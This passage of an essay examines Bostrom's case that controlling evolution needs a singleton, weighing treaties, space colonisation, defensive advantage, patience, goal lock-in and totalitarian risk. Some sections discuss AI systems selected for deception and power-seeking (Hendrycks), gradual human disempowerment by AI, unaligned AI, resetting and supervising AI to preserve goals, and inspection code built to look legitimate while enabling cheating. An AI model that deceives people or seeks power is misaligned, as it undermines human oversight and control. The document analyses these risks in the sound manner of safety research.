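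Bostrom calls such a war a "detour" because he thinks it would end in a singleton anyway. The winning alliance would have no competitors left and could enforce basic laws on its members. To last, it would also have to stop new types of agent from arising inside it and overturning its constitution. That would probably require separate taxes for eudaemonic and other agents and a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. Bostrom thinks people could create a singleton directly with less destruction. The war might also kill everyone, a risk his scenario excludes by assuming that nobody uses a doomsday weapon.

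The detour assumes that one alliance wins. Two alliances might fight to a standstill, each with permanently loyal members, and selection could then continue between them. But if technology can bind agents to an alliance forever, it could presumably bind both alliances to a treaty forever. They could promise to protect eudaemonic agents and otherwise remain separate.

### Whether a treaty would be enough

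Suppose the two powers in the example sign a treaty that requires each to keep 15 percent of its wealth in the hands of eudaemonic agents. Both now grow at 2.85 percent, so neither falls behind. Each keeps its own army, courts and territory, and no agency has authority over both. In his 2005 note, Bostrom lists among a singleton's powers the ability to prevent threats to its own existence and general control over taxes and territory. The treaty provides neither, so on that definition two independent powers have controlled evolution without a singleton.

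Bostrom could reply that a treaty that works this well is itself a singleton, since he counts stable alliances as singletons. But this makes the term so broad that his claim is almost true by definition, and he states the weaker version himself in the chapter's conclusion: "Long-term control of evolution requires global coordination."

The argument depends on some rivals avoiding the burden of the policy, but powers can share that burden and still compete in other ways. The remaining disagreement is about whether they would keep to a narrow treaty.

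Slow growth would make this easier. A power that broke the treaty would need almost seven years to get 1 percent ahead, so inspectors would have plenty of time to notice. If both economies grew a hundred times faster, gaining the same lead would take less than four weeks.

Inspectors can count missiles, but they have no accepted test for whether a program is conscious, let alone whether it is enjoying itself. A power might meet its quota with millions of nearly idle minds that cost almost nothing to run. A singleton's tax officials would face the same difficulty, though they could rewrite a bad rule without a rival's agreement.

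A narrow treaty would not bind powers that never signed it, including any founded later. It would not divide the cosmic commons unless its members had agreed on how to do so, and a member whose values changed might withdraw. These gaps would give members reasons to extend the treaty, and after enough extensions it might have the powers of a world government. Bostrom's argument is therefore better as a prediction that successful treaties tend to lead to a singleton than as proof that every solution must begin with one.

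In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) argues that the United Nations is ineffective because it rests on national sovereignty, which lets countries use it to pursue their own interests. He proposes a federal world government that would handle only matters that countries can't handle themselves. If this government could overrule its members on those matters, it would probably count as a singleton, although most laws would still be national or local.

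### Laws for distant colonies

Any global arrangement becomes incomplete once people settle beyond its reach. Bostrom responds in a note that a singleton could design its colonists to have a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, one of which would require them to give their descendants the same desire. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the probability of defection would approach zero. The singleton could postpone settling space widely until it knew how to do this.

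Even if each colony's chance of defecting approaches zero, it may not be low enough, because the number of colonies also grows. The chance must fall faster than the number of colonies rises. Suppose the first colony has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting and the number of colonies doubles each generation. If the chance stays the same, the twentieth doubling produces about a million colonies, and one of them will defect on average. If better checks cut the chance by three-quarters each generation, the expected total number of defections stays below two millionths however long the expansion lasts.

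These figures also depend on each defection being independent. But every colony would share any mistake in the original, and checking copies against the original can't reveal it.

Phil Torres doubts that anyone could govern space. Torres (2018) argued in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, that settlers would evolve and modify themselves into many species that neither understand nor trust one another. Each would arm in self-defence, and its neighbours would see a threat and arm too. On Earth, people escape this spiral by setting up a state that can punish violence, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. But no police force can work between stars, because ships and messages take too long. If a ship left for the star Gliese 581, about 20 light-years away, at a quarter of the speed of light, Earth would wait about a century to hear that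 it had arrived.

Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because among so many civilisations a victim might not know who had attacked. Yet in a LessWrong post, *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (2017), Torres had written that only a superintelligent singleton could prevent constant war among people on Earth. If peace requires a singleton and no singleton could govern space, people have a strong reason to stay on Earth, and Torres recommends delaying colonisation for as long as possible.

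The point about delays doesn't refute Bostrom's proposal, because the proposal relies on colonists wanting to obey the law rather than on sending police. The prediction that settlers will change beyond recognition is a more serious objection, because it suggests that they might stop wanting to obey it.

The philosopher John Danaher questions whether distance makes war more likely. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), he argues that colonies that don't share resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about, and asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. This argument is persuasive for settled colonies with enough resources of their own, but less persuasive for colonies racing for the same empty stars.

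In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Cirkovic (2018) replies that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system, and years or decades between neighbouring stars. Cirkovic thinks the delays between neighbouring stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He expects some of the problems that Torres describes only across a galaxy or between galaxies, where delays reach thousands or millions of years.

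He also thinks Torres's fear of weapons that could destroy a galaxy is unreasonable. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least ten million years and as much energy as converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy. He expects defenders of a planetary system to have an overwhelming advantage over invaders, which would weaken Bostrom's argument as well as Torres's.

Cirkovic is less convincing when he suggests that natural selection may stop acting on uploads. He points out that they would have no genes to pass on and little need to compete, but selection doesn't require genes. Later in the same paper, he describes selection among machines when he expects one that maximises spaceships to defeat one that maximises paperclips and fill the universe with its own values.

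In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people should not colonise the solar system, partly because colonies could redirect asteroids at Earth. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he expects space to be "extremely offense dominant", meaning that attacking would be easier than defending. Cirkovic takes the opposite view, though he is mostly considering greater distances. Deudney also points out that a world government would become one of many governments once people lived on other worlds, and he fears that outside threats would make it more authoritarian.

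Crawford answers that Earth could include new colonies in a federation from their founding. Deudney considered an interplanetary government but dismissed it as impractical, partly because attempts to federate the British Empire had failed. Crawford prefers the example of the United States, which grew from thirteen states to fifty, though he acknowledges that federation did not prevent a civil war. He borrows Deudney's idea of "effective distance", measured by how long a message takes. In 1787, a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks, while a signal now reaches Pluto in about five hours.

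This is a good answer for the solar system, where slow communication would not prevent ordinary government, but not for places far beyond it. Sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply would take more than eight years, so colonies there would have to govern themselves or follow laws built into them before they left.

Bostrom, Torres and Deudney all see reasons to delay settlement. Ord estimates that waiting would waste very little. But everyone able to launch a ship would have to wait, and the first group to leave could claim the nearest stars. Keeping them all at home would require global coordination, and that coordination would have to work before anyone built the obedient colonists in Bostrom's note.

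## When valued traits could survive without a singleton

Anyone who rejects a step of Bostrom's argument can hope that valued traits will survive among many independent powers with no singleton above them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi classifies the ways this could happen and considers how much to rely on them.

### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. A market that people set up on purpose, for instance to lower prices, does not make a future evolutionary. Neither does a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied, provided the dominant powers would have accepted it beforehand.

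His main example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers themselves, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Jared Diamond, who writes popular books on prehistory, called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake because nobody chose it.

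The example shows that competition can override what people want for a very long time. It is weaker evidence that competition removes everything worth having, because farmers still sang and fell in love.

Competition seems less decisive today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hold back their economies. Yet no rival has displaced these countries as a result. Assadi suspects that rapid technological change is part of the reason. A custom that helps a country at one level of technology may be useless at the next, so selection never has time to finish. It would have time if technology eventually stopped changing, as Hanson assumed in his model of settlement.

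Assadi thinks that three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong defensive advantage. He finds it hard to see how people could prevent one if they had none of these. If it really would be impossible, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

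Assadi doesn't put numbers on the right-hand side. Someone who gives each of the three an even chance would get a lower bound of 12.5 percent. A bound of 1 percent would require about 78 percent confidence in each, or 99 percent confidence in one. Assadi adds that the result needs scaling down for the chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI.

He is cautious about how likely each is. The highest level at which people organise has risen over history, which suggests a world government, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even one that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have covered only a small part of the time Earth has left. He is no more confident about the other two, and concludes only that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

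The bound holds only if the list of three conditions is complete. Some values might survive without any of them if patient agents can compete as well as anyone, or if machines can copy their goals exactly. The true probability could then be below the bound.

### Agreements that rivals could trust

Bostrom's last step is that only a power without rivals can permanently keep a policy that would put it at a competitive disadvantage. This would be wrong if rivals could coordinate strongly enough. People do sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their fishing ground into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves. On a much larger scale, countries agreed to limit the chemicals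 that were destroying the ozone layer.

Alanya is an encouraging case, but cheating there is easy to detect because a fisher sees at once when someone else has taken his spot. Powers that want to protect eudaemonic agents would have to check on each other across great distances, with no accepted test for consciousness.

To explain why rational powers fail to agree, Assadi draws on James Fearon, a political scientist who asked in 1995 why states fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the losses. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 10 from the fighting. The first expects to gain 50 from a war and the second expects 30. Both should therefore prefer any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 to war.

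They may still fight if they disagree about the odds. If the second country thinks its own chance is 70 percent, it expects 60 from a war. The first still wants at least 50, so dividing a territory worth 100 cannot satisfy both. The second country could try to prove its strength, but doing so might reveal the secrets on which that strength depends. Assadi's example is the United States, which might find it hard to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy.

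Agreement about the odds may not be enough either. If the first country gets 60 percent of the territory, it will be stronger next year and may demand the rest. No court can hold sovereign states to an agreement the way a domestic court can hold people to a contract.

Future technology might help with both problems. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for proving a statement true without revealing anything else, and something like it might let a state prove its strength safely. Reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader is bluffing. States could put money into escrow when they sign a treaty and lose it if they break the treaty. They might also work together to build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce the agreement on their makers.

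But joint engineering requires each side to trust the other's work. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which entrants wrote inspection software that looked legitimate to expert readers but let a country cheat. The winning program made a detector accept an object with only a little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping the real ones.

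Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems will avoid this problem by showing each other their code, as some writers expect. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier to read than a human brain. He weakly expects people to get better at bargaining, because it is useful, but sees no strong reason to think that technology will favour honesty over deception.

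Prosperity might also make agreement easier. The richer people are, the less they value each additional dollar they could take from a neighbour, so they have less to gain by fighting. As Assadi notes, though, this depends on how quickly modern people become satisfied, and that could change. Selection might well favour agents who are never satisfied.

### Territory that is hard to take

A power with a strong enough defence can ignore its rivals and may survive even if it falls behind them. Bostrom says little about this possibility. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, as a precedent. For a long time no farmers had ships that could reach the islands, so the hunter-gatherers there didn't have to compete with them, and a few still live by hunting and gathering. The sea protected the islanders less once other people learned to cross it.

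In the earlier example, two powers start at the same size, but only one taxes outsourcers to support eudaemonic agents. This example gives a rough idea of how strong a defence would need to be. Suppose growth ends once the power without the tax has doubled 44 times and is using the Sun's whole output.

| Share kept by eudaemonic agents | Size of the unrestrained power relative to the restrained one |
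|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times |
| 15% | 4.6 times |
| 50% | about 160 times |
| 90% | about 9,400 times |

If conquest took five times the defender's resources, the power with a 15 percent share would be safe, but the power with a 90 percent share would be safe only if conquest took thousands of times its resources. The required defensive advantage would rise if several rivals attacked together. A moderate defensive advantage could therefore protect a modest policy, at least in a solar system where growth must end.

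Distance might give defenders a much greater advantage, although Cirkovic and Deudney disagree about whether space favours them. Assadi mentions one case in which it certainly would. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them, so any power that controlled a whole group by then would be permanently safe from powers in other groups. But it would first have to hold out for longer than the universe has existed, and rivals within the same group could still reach each other.

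Even a perfect defence doesn't slow the race for unclaimed stars or stop selection at home. Each power would have to do inside its borders what Bostrom wants a singleton to do everywhere, and some would do it badly or not at all. Good values could then survive in some places without prevailing overall. Assadi is unsure whether technology will ultimately favour defence. He also notes, crediting the researcher Lukas Finnveden, that the problem would return whenever civilisations from different planets met.

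### Whether patience can replace protection

In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano challenged the assumption that competition will eliminate agents with good values. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want to use them for. Like Shulman's Eudaimonians, someone who wants a universe full of happy people can expand as fast as a selfish rival, or join with others to stop him, and use her resources for that goal later. If she keeps up with him, selection does not favor his values over hers.

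On this view, selection favours patience. Suppose two groups of investors both earn 5 percent a year, but one spends 4 percent of its wealth each year and the other spends 1 percent. If the patient group starts with 1 percent of all wealth, it will own half after about 153 years. Christiano expected the same process to give increasing influence to people who care what happens in a thousand years.

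He had to explain why history doesn't look like this. Part of his answer is that animals, including people, rarely work backward from a distant goal, so they evolved to desire food, status or sex directly. People also cannot ensure that their children share their values. A charitable foundation has a similar problem, because it has to hire new staff, whose values gradually replace the founder's. Machines that plan far ahead and pass on their goals exactly would have neither problem.

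Christiano expected a more altruistic future because people's selfish wishes mostly concern their own lifetimes. He also thought that altruists might create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources, because other people have little reason to fill the universe with happy lives.

But patient people aren't necessarily good. A religious fanatic may care a great deal about who rules in a thousand years and save just as diligently. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument, ends with deep uncertainty. Its author thinks nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good.

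Patient agents also have to stop saving eventually, or they will never act on their good intentions. If their rivals are still saving at that point, the patient agents start to fall behind. Shulman's settlers avoid this problem because their race ends when they run out of reachable galaxies, but they must then be able to hold what they have won. For this reason, Assadi discusses patience under the heading of defensive advantage. Patience can preserve an agent's values through a period of competition, but the agent then needs a defence or a treaty.

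### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano (2019) returned to the subject with AI in mind in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposed that for any strategy an AI with goals unlike ours could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar strategy and gain about as much "flexible influence". By this he means power that its owner can later use for almost any purpose. On this assumption, people with good values who began with 99 percent of the world's resources should end up with roughly 99 percent of the influence.

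He assumed this for the sake of argument and admitted many exceptions. Some goals are easier to pursue than others. People can more easily train an AI or build an institution to pursue a goal when they can check whether it has succeeded, which gives profit an advantage over wisdom. Large groups can also coordinate more easily around simple goals.

Other exceptions come from involving people at all. If a group needs living humans to decide what its resources are for, it must keep them alive and protect them from manipulation. An AI whose goals are already settled doesn't have to do either. A ruthless competitor can also threaten to destroy things other people care about, and those people can't easily make the same threat.

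A game from a later online discussion shows how this last advantage works. At most one of two players can win. The cautious player values her own win at 3, her rival's win at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. The reckless player values his own win at 3 and everything else at 0. The players take turns, and each may pass, surrender or press a button that gives the presser a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of causing the disaster. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

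The cautious player moves first. If she passes, her rival will press the button, because he prefers a 60 percent chance of winning to a 50 percent chance. Her expected payoff would then be only 1.2. Pressing the button herself is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders. Both players have the same button and the same odds, but she would rather see him win than risk the disaster.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, objected that an AI that defers to its users may copy their mistakes, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to imitate it. Christiano answered that he meant the AI should defer to what users would want on reflection. A user could want useful resources and continued control over them, and the AI could work out which resources were useful. He agreed, though, that people may not understand or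 care about the long-term future. He was particularly worried that they would hand their resources to an unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time".

That last exception seems the most serious, because competitive skill doesn't help people who have given away what they were competing with. Dai also pointed out that if the assumption proved false or too hard to make true, it would make more sense to seek enough power to prevent unaligned AI altogether, or to get the world's governments to do so together. Someone who gives up on patience may therefore end up favoring a singleton or a treaty again.

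### If copies never change

Selection needs variation, and no new types would appear if every agent could keep its goals and pass them on perfectly. Bostrom accepted that software can avoid copying errors but thought that a mind would still change as it learned. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that an institution could prevent most of that change too. They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

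Storage is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a particular bit wrong, and the errors are independent. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of error falls to about three in a million. With eleven copies, it is less than one in a thousand trillion. An institution could keep copies in many places, so no local accident would destroy them all.

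Learning is harder to control, because an AI that acts in the world has to take in new facts, and its values may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution regularly reset its AI systems to a tested version. In a hard case, it could start several fresh copies of that version, explain the case to each in a different way, and let them debate and vote. Other systems could supervise those that had to learn a lot. If some argument always changed the minds of those who heard it, a very conservative institution could keep its systems from hearing it, or even halt progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to, although they can't rule out every source.

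This is a good answer to Bostrom's claim that nobody could stop dangerous types from arising, but much of it assumes an institution that already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". Such an institution can use slow and wasteful checks because it can forbid everyone else to skip them. A power without that dominance couldn't. If resets and supervision slowed its growth by a twentieth, it would fall behind a rival that skipped them exactly as fast as the power that kept 15 percent of its wealth with eudaemonic agents.

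Finnveden and colleagues describe a way for values to stabilize with less control. Technology would have to stop changing, people would have to stop dying of old age, and anyone would have to be able to give an AI any goal cheaply and reliably. These AIs would also have to be equally good at gathering resources whatever their goals. This last condition is close to Christiano's assumption.

Whether the initial mix of values lasts depends on whether all types grow at the same rate. Suppose three types copy themselves perfectly and no new type ever appears. The first starts with 60 percent of all resources and grows at 2.8 percent a year, the second has 39 percent and grows at 2.9 percent, and the third has 1 percent and grows at 3 percent. The third owns half of everything after about 3,700 years and eventually almost all of it. Even without new variation, selection acts on the differences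 present at the start until almost none remain. If all three types grew at the same rate, their shares would stay at 60, 39 and 1 percent indefinitely.

Accurate copying therefore makes the starting mix more important. The original shares last if all types grow at the same rate, but otherwise the fastest-growing type in the original population wins, however small it was, and no later mutation can displace it. A bad choice by the founders is a concern in both cases.

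The initial mix still may not determine everything, because agents may deliberately change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made through processes it endorses, such as votes or moral reflection. Assadi considers several ways values might converge, though he doesn't claim that any of them will happen. Many political disagreements could turn out to be about facts, and better evidence would settle those. If people can discover moral truths, future people may know them as well as they know physics. Even if there are no moral truths, careful reflection might lead most people to similar conclusions.

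Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* supports such hopes with an analogy. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to shape metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. A very good future could likewise be a narrow target that people hit because they aim at it. The analogy helps only if enough of the powers are aiming at such a future. Engineers also had the advantage of being able to see whether their machines flew.

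### Selection among AI systems

Some writers think that competition is already selecting humanity's successors and that these hopes come too late. Dan Hendrycks made an early version of this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Companies and armed forces compete, so they adopt the AI systems that serve them best and give those systems increasing autonomy. Hendrycks argued that Lewontin's conditions would hold for AI systems and that selection would favour selfish ones, including systems that deceive people or gain power. He proposed designing AI systems with better motives and building institutions that reward cooperation.

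Exact copying offers little protection against this process. In Hendrycks's account, the variation comes from developers, who keep releasing new systems to try to beat their rivals, so it would continue even if each system copied itself perfectly. What customers and governments reward matters more. If they reliably refused to buy deceptive systems, selection would favour honest systems, but also systems that were good at hiding their deception. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well buyers can tell the two apart.

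*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI tried to seize power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, consumers, voters and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Alexander's coffee plantation likewise had less reason to serve its workers once a robot could pick the coffee. These effects can reinforce each other, as when companies that no longer employ many people use their wealth to influence the law.

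This challenges the argument from patience, because saving works only for people who have something to save and a government that protects it. Someone who lives on wages can't live off investments for a thousand years, and a shareholder's claim on a company is worth little if the courts stop enforcing it. But people start with nearly all the property and political power. If their AI systems did what they wanted, they could use them to notice the danger, and then vote for laws against it. Whether they would do so in time is the coordination question that Assadi left open.

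### What each condition would take

The four conditions work best together. For example, patient agents need somewhere safe to use what they have saved, and accurate copying preserves their reasons for saving it.

| Condition | What it denies in the argument for a singleton | What it requires | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordination | That only a power without rivals can keep a costly policy | Promises that rivals can check and enforce, including on powers founded later | Whether inspectors can catch hidden cheating, and whether treaties survive when breaking them would pay |
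| Strong defensive advantage | That a power which falls behind will disappear | Attack that costs many times more than defence, plus control of selection at home | The relative costs of attack and defence as weapons change, and the difficulty of moving forces between stars |
| Patience | That competition eliminates agents with good values | Good values among the patient, equal skill at gathering resources, and a safe time to stop saving | Whether AI systems with complex goals compete as well as those with simple ones, and whether people keep control of their resources |
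| Accurate copying | That nobody can stop new, fitter types from arising | Stable goals in minds that keep learning, at little cost to growth, and an acceptable starting mix | Whether AI systems keep their goals through long use and retraining, and how much the checks slow them down |

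## What a singleton could cost and whether it would last

Even if none of these conditions holds and only a singleton could protect what people value, building one could still be a mistake. Its rulers might oppress everyone else. They might rule kindly but make mistaken values permanent. Or they might lose control of competition among their own officials and subjects, in which case people would have taken the risks of a singleton without getting its protection.

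### A government with nobody outside it

Bostrom warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, but he didn't discuss how likely this was. Caplan did, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan describes totalitarian governments as trying to remake human nature, not just stay in power. In the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. The main ones didn't last long, and he asks whether that was inherent to totalitarianism or a matter of luck.

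Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that totalitarian rule didn't last in Germany, the Soviet Union and China. The Nazis fell because they lost a war, not because Germans rose against them. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and communist rule was most secure when millions were starving. Their successors loosened control. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let markets return to China, and Gorbachev began reforms that he couldn't stop. Caplan's main explanation is that senior officials could see people in freer countries living richer and happier lives, and lost faith in their own system.

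A regime that shuts its borders, as North Korea has done, stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian government therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to foreign ideas and becoming weak. A world government wouldn't face this choice, because its officials would have no freer country to compare with their own and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even make it more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all dangerous change".

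Bostrom wants a singleton because rivals penalise any policy that holds back growth. That includes spending on prison camps as well as on poetry, so a government without rivals could fund either. People also couldn't leave a singleton. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this objection to world government, under which nobody could "vote with their feet".

Competition between governments is an imperfect check on cruelty, since it penalises cruelty only where it puts a government at a disadvantage. If Fogel was right that slavery in the American South was efficient, rivals would not have ended it by growing faster than the South.

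Caplan worries less about surveillance than about anything that solves the problem of succession. The later Soviet leaders kept a whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so cameras would have added little to their control. Brain scans that exposed secret sceptics in the ruling party would help a regime much more, as would drugs that kept a dictator young. In Bostrom's imagined war, agents use mind-scanning and motivation control to bind themselves to an alliance. A tyrant could use the same technology to guarantee the loyalty of every official.

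Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, but he called his estimates guesswork.

| What Caplan assumes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
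| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures imply that he gave the world at most a 20 percent chance of becoming a single country, because a quarter of anything higher would exceed his overall 5 percent. On Econlib (2008), he wrote that a totalitarian world order was probably more likely than most people think. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than 5 percent. There is no record of past world governments to check either view against.

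Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but might not stay that way, and nobody outside it would be left to put it right. Bostrom also thought that a country might subjugate the rest of the world after a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology. Caplan doubted that anyone could keep such a breakthrough secret for long enough. His 25 percent estimate therefore mostly covers governments that start as democracies and turn totalitarian. It applies little to Alexander's Gardener, which would take power through the kind of breakthrough that Caplan discounted.

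Some people in the same debate thought it focused too much on government. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained of a libertarian bias among people who study catastrophes, and pointed out that anarchy has risks too. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people are too quick to believe that it is doomed. He adds that totalitarian governments are bad at seeing disasters coming, because nobody dares to report them. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An official who noticed that a new type of upload was spreading too fast might keep quiet for the same reason.

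### Mistakes that nobody could correct

A singleton could be a disaster without being cruel. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world government that aims to last as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased. It might be very good at this, stopping any rival from arising and letting a contented population shrink until nobody was left.

Hanson invented and has long promoted *futarchy*, a form of government in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), an interview with him, reports that several organisations are testing it. He used to think that present forms of government were too incompetent to run a world for long, but he now worries that a futarchy might be competent enough to do so. It might save civilisation if it had a long-term goal that ruled out collapse,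 but its effectiveness would make it dangerous if the goal were bad.

A small error in Bostrom's policy could become a very large one. His singleton taxes outsourcers and subsidises eudaemonic minds, so it needs a test for which minds are conscious. If the test is wrong, the singleton could spend trillions of years subsidising machines that feel nothing. Ten independent powers might make the same mistake, but they could also try different tests. If each had a 30 percent chance of choosing a good one, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 97 percent chance that at least one succeeded. On average, only 30 percent of their resources would be well spent, the same as for the singleton, but the others might learn from the one that got it right.

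The methods that Finnveden and colleagues propose for keeping an institution's goals unchanged would also preserve any mistake in those goals. They make an exception for changes that the institution itself endorses, such as by a vote, but this helps only if the people or machines voting can still recognise the mistake. If a very good future is a narrow target, as Forethought suggests it could be, a singleton that fixed its goals early would probably miss it.

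The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic worry about wanting so much control. In a January 2024 essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AGI, he revisits Alexander's choice between central authority, where "you risk Stalin", and freedom, where people stay stuck in multipolar traps. Alexander calls this a really hard problem. But by the end of his own essay Alexander wants a Gardener over the entire universe, and Carlsmith concludes that Alexander "will risk Stalin, at least substantially".

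Carlsmith traces this to what he calls *deep atheism*, a mistrust of nature that extends to intelligence. Someone who trusts neither evolution nor markets nor other minds to produce good things will want to take charge of everything. He finds this attitude in Alexander and even more in Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. In the most abstract version of this view, agents with different values compete for power, every capable agent would like to control the universe, and a tyrant is objectionable only because his values differ from ours.

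This leaves out much of what people have learned about power. Planned economies failed, and planned cities were often unpleasant to live in, including some that well-meaning people designed. Carlsmith thinks pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances are partly responses to such failures, and that people forget the reasons for them when they think only about whose values win. He also thinks the abstract view exaggerates how much agents want. An agent who soon has enough has little reason to fight for a galaxy, and accepting power that others freely offer is very different from setting out to become a dictator.

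He still accepts some control. He thinks it should be illegal to build bioweapons in a basement, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, people should follow it. But he leaves open the questions that would decide whether Alexander is right. Nobody knows how much of a disadvantage goodness is in competition, how well minds smarter than people would coordinate without a ruler, or where the present economy would lead if nobody steered it. He also doesn't say which dangers would justify risking which kind of tyrant.

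His examples suggest a distinction that Alexander does not discuss. A ban on bioweapons controls one activity and leaves people free to disagree about nearly everything else, and a parliament could repeal it if it turned out to be a mistake. But a Gardener that optimises the universe for human values has to decide what those values are.

### Competition inside a singleton

A singleton would have no competitors at its own level, but people inside it would still compete for its offices, parties would compete for its budget, and customs would spread from place to place. Hanson (2026), in *Why Excess Regulation?*, describes the world as many evolving systems that influence each other, including nations, parties, firms, cultures and charities, and says they differ greatly in how fast they can find and adopt better ways to compete. Uniting all nations would remove only one of these systems.

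Suppose 10 percent of the recruits to a world government will do anything for power, and at each of five promotions they are twice as likely to advance as their colleagues. They would then hold about 78 percent of the top posts. This is only sorting, since nobody has reproduced. It becomes selection in Lewontin's sense if the winners choose successors like themselves or rewrite the rules of promotion.

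Wealth creates a similar problem. In the earlier tax example, eudaemonic agents own 15 percent of everything and the outsourcers own the rest. The outsourcers would grow faster without the tax, so the group with most of the wealth would always have a reason to get rid of it. Bostrom argues against relying on markets partly because non-eudaemonic agents could influence governments, but they could influence a singleton too.

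He acknowledges that a singleton would have to guard against threats from inside, and proposes that it regulate its "internal ecology" of agents. Besides using taxes and bans, the singleton could restrict what non-eudaemonic entities may own. It wouldn't need to forbid every experiment in advance, which would produce the static society he wants to avoid, because it could intervene later if a development threatened its constitution.

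A singleton has an advantage over a world of rival powers because a common authority can change the rules when a competitor finds a loophole, whereas rival powers would first have to agree. But someone has to notice the loophole and want to close it. This power protects eudaemonic agents only while the people or machines that hold it are still eudaemonic themselves, or at least still care about those who are. If the singleton has a bad constitution, the same power protects that constitution.

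Bodies control competition among their cells fairly well, partly because over hundreds of millions of years, animals that were worse at suppressing cancer died sooner and left fewer offspring. The first singleton would have to work even though no similar process had eliminated bad designs beforehand.

### Whether a world government would decay

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson similarly asks whether a world government would be more like a field of competitors or a single organism, firm or program. Life on Earth as a whole has kept accumulating innovations, while individual organisms grow for a time, decline and die. Industries with many firms tend to keep improving, but the firms in them grow more slowly as they age. Large software systems become more tangled and harder to change, until somebody discards them and starts again. Legal systems become tangled too, though a ruler occasionally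 simplifies one, as Justinian did with Roman law.

He leaves the question open but lists some reasons for concern. As outside threats weaken, politicians can concentrate on fighting each other, and interest groups on capturing wealth that others produce. Governments also become freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. In December 2023 he added a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that premodern states became more vulnerable with age.

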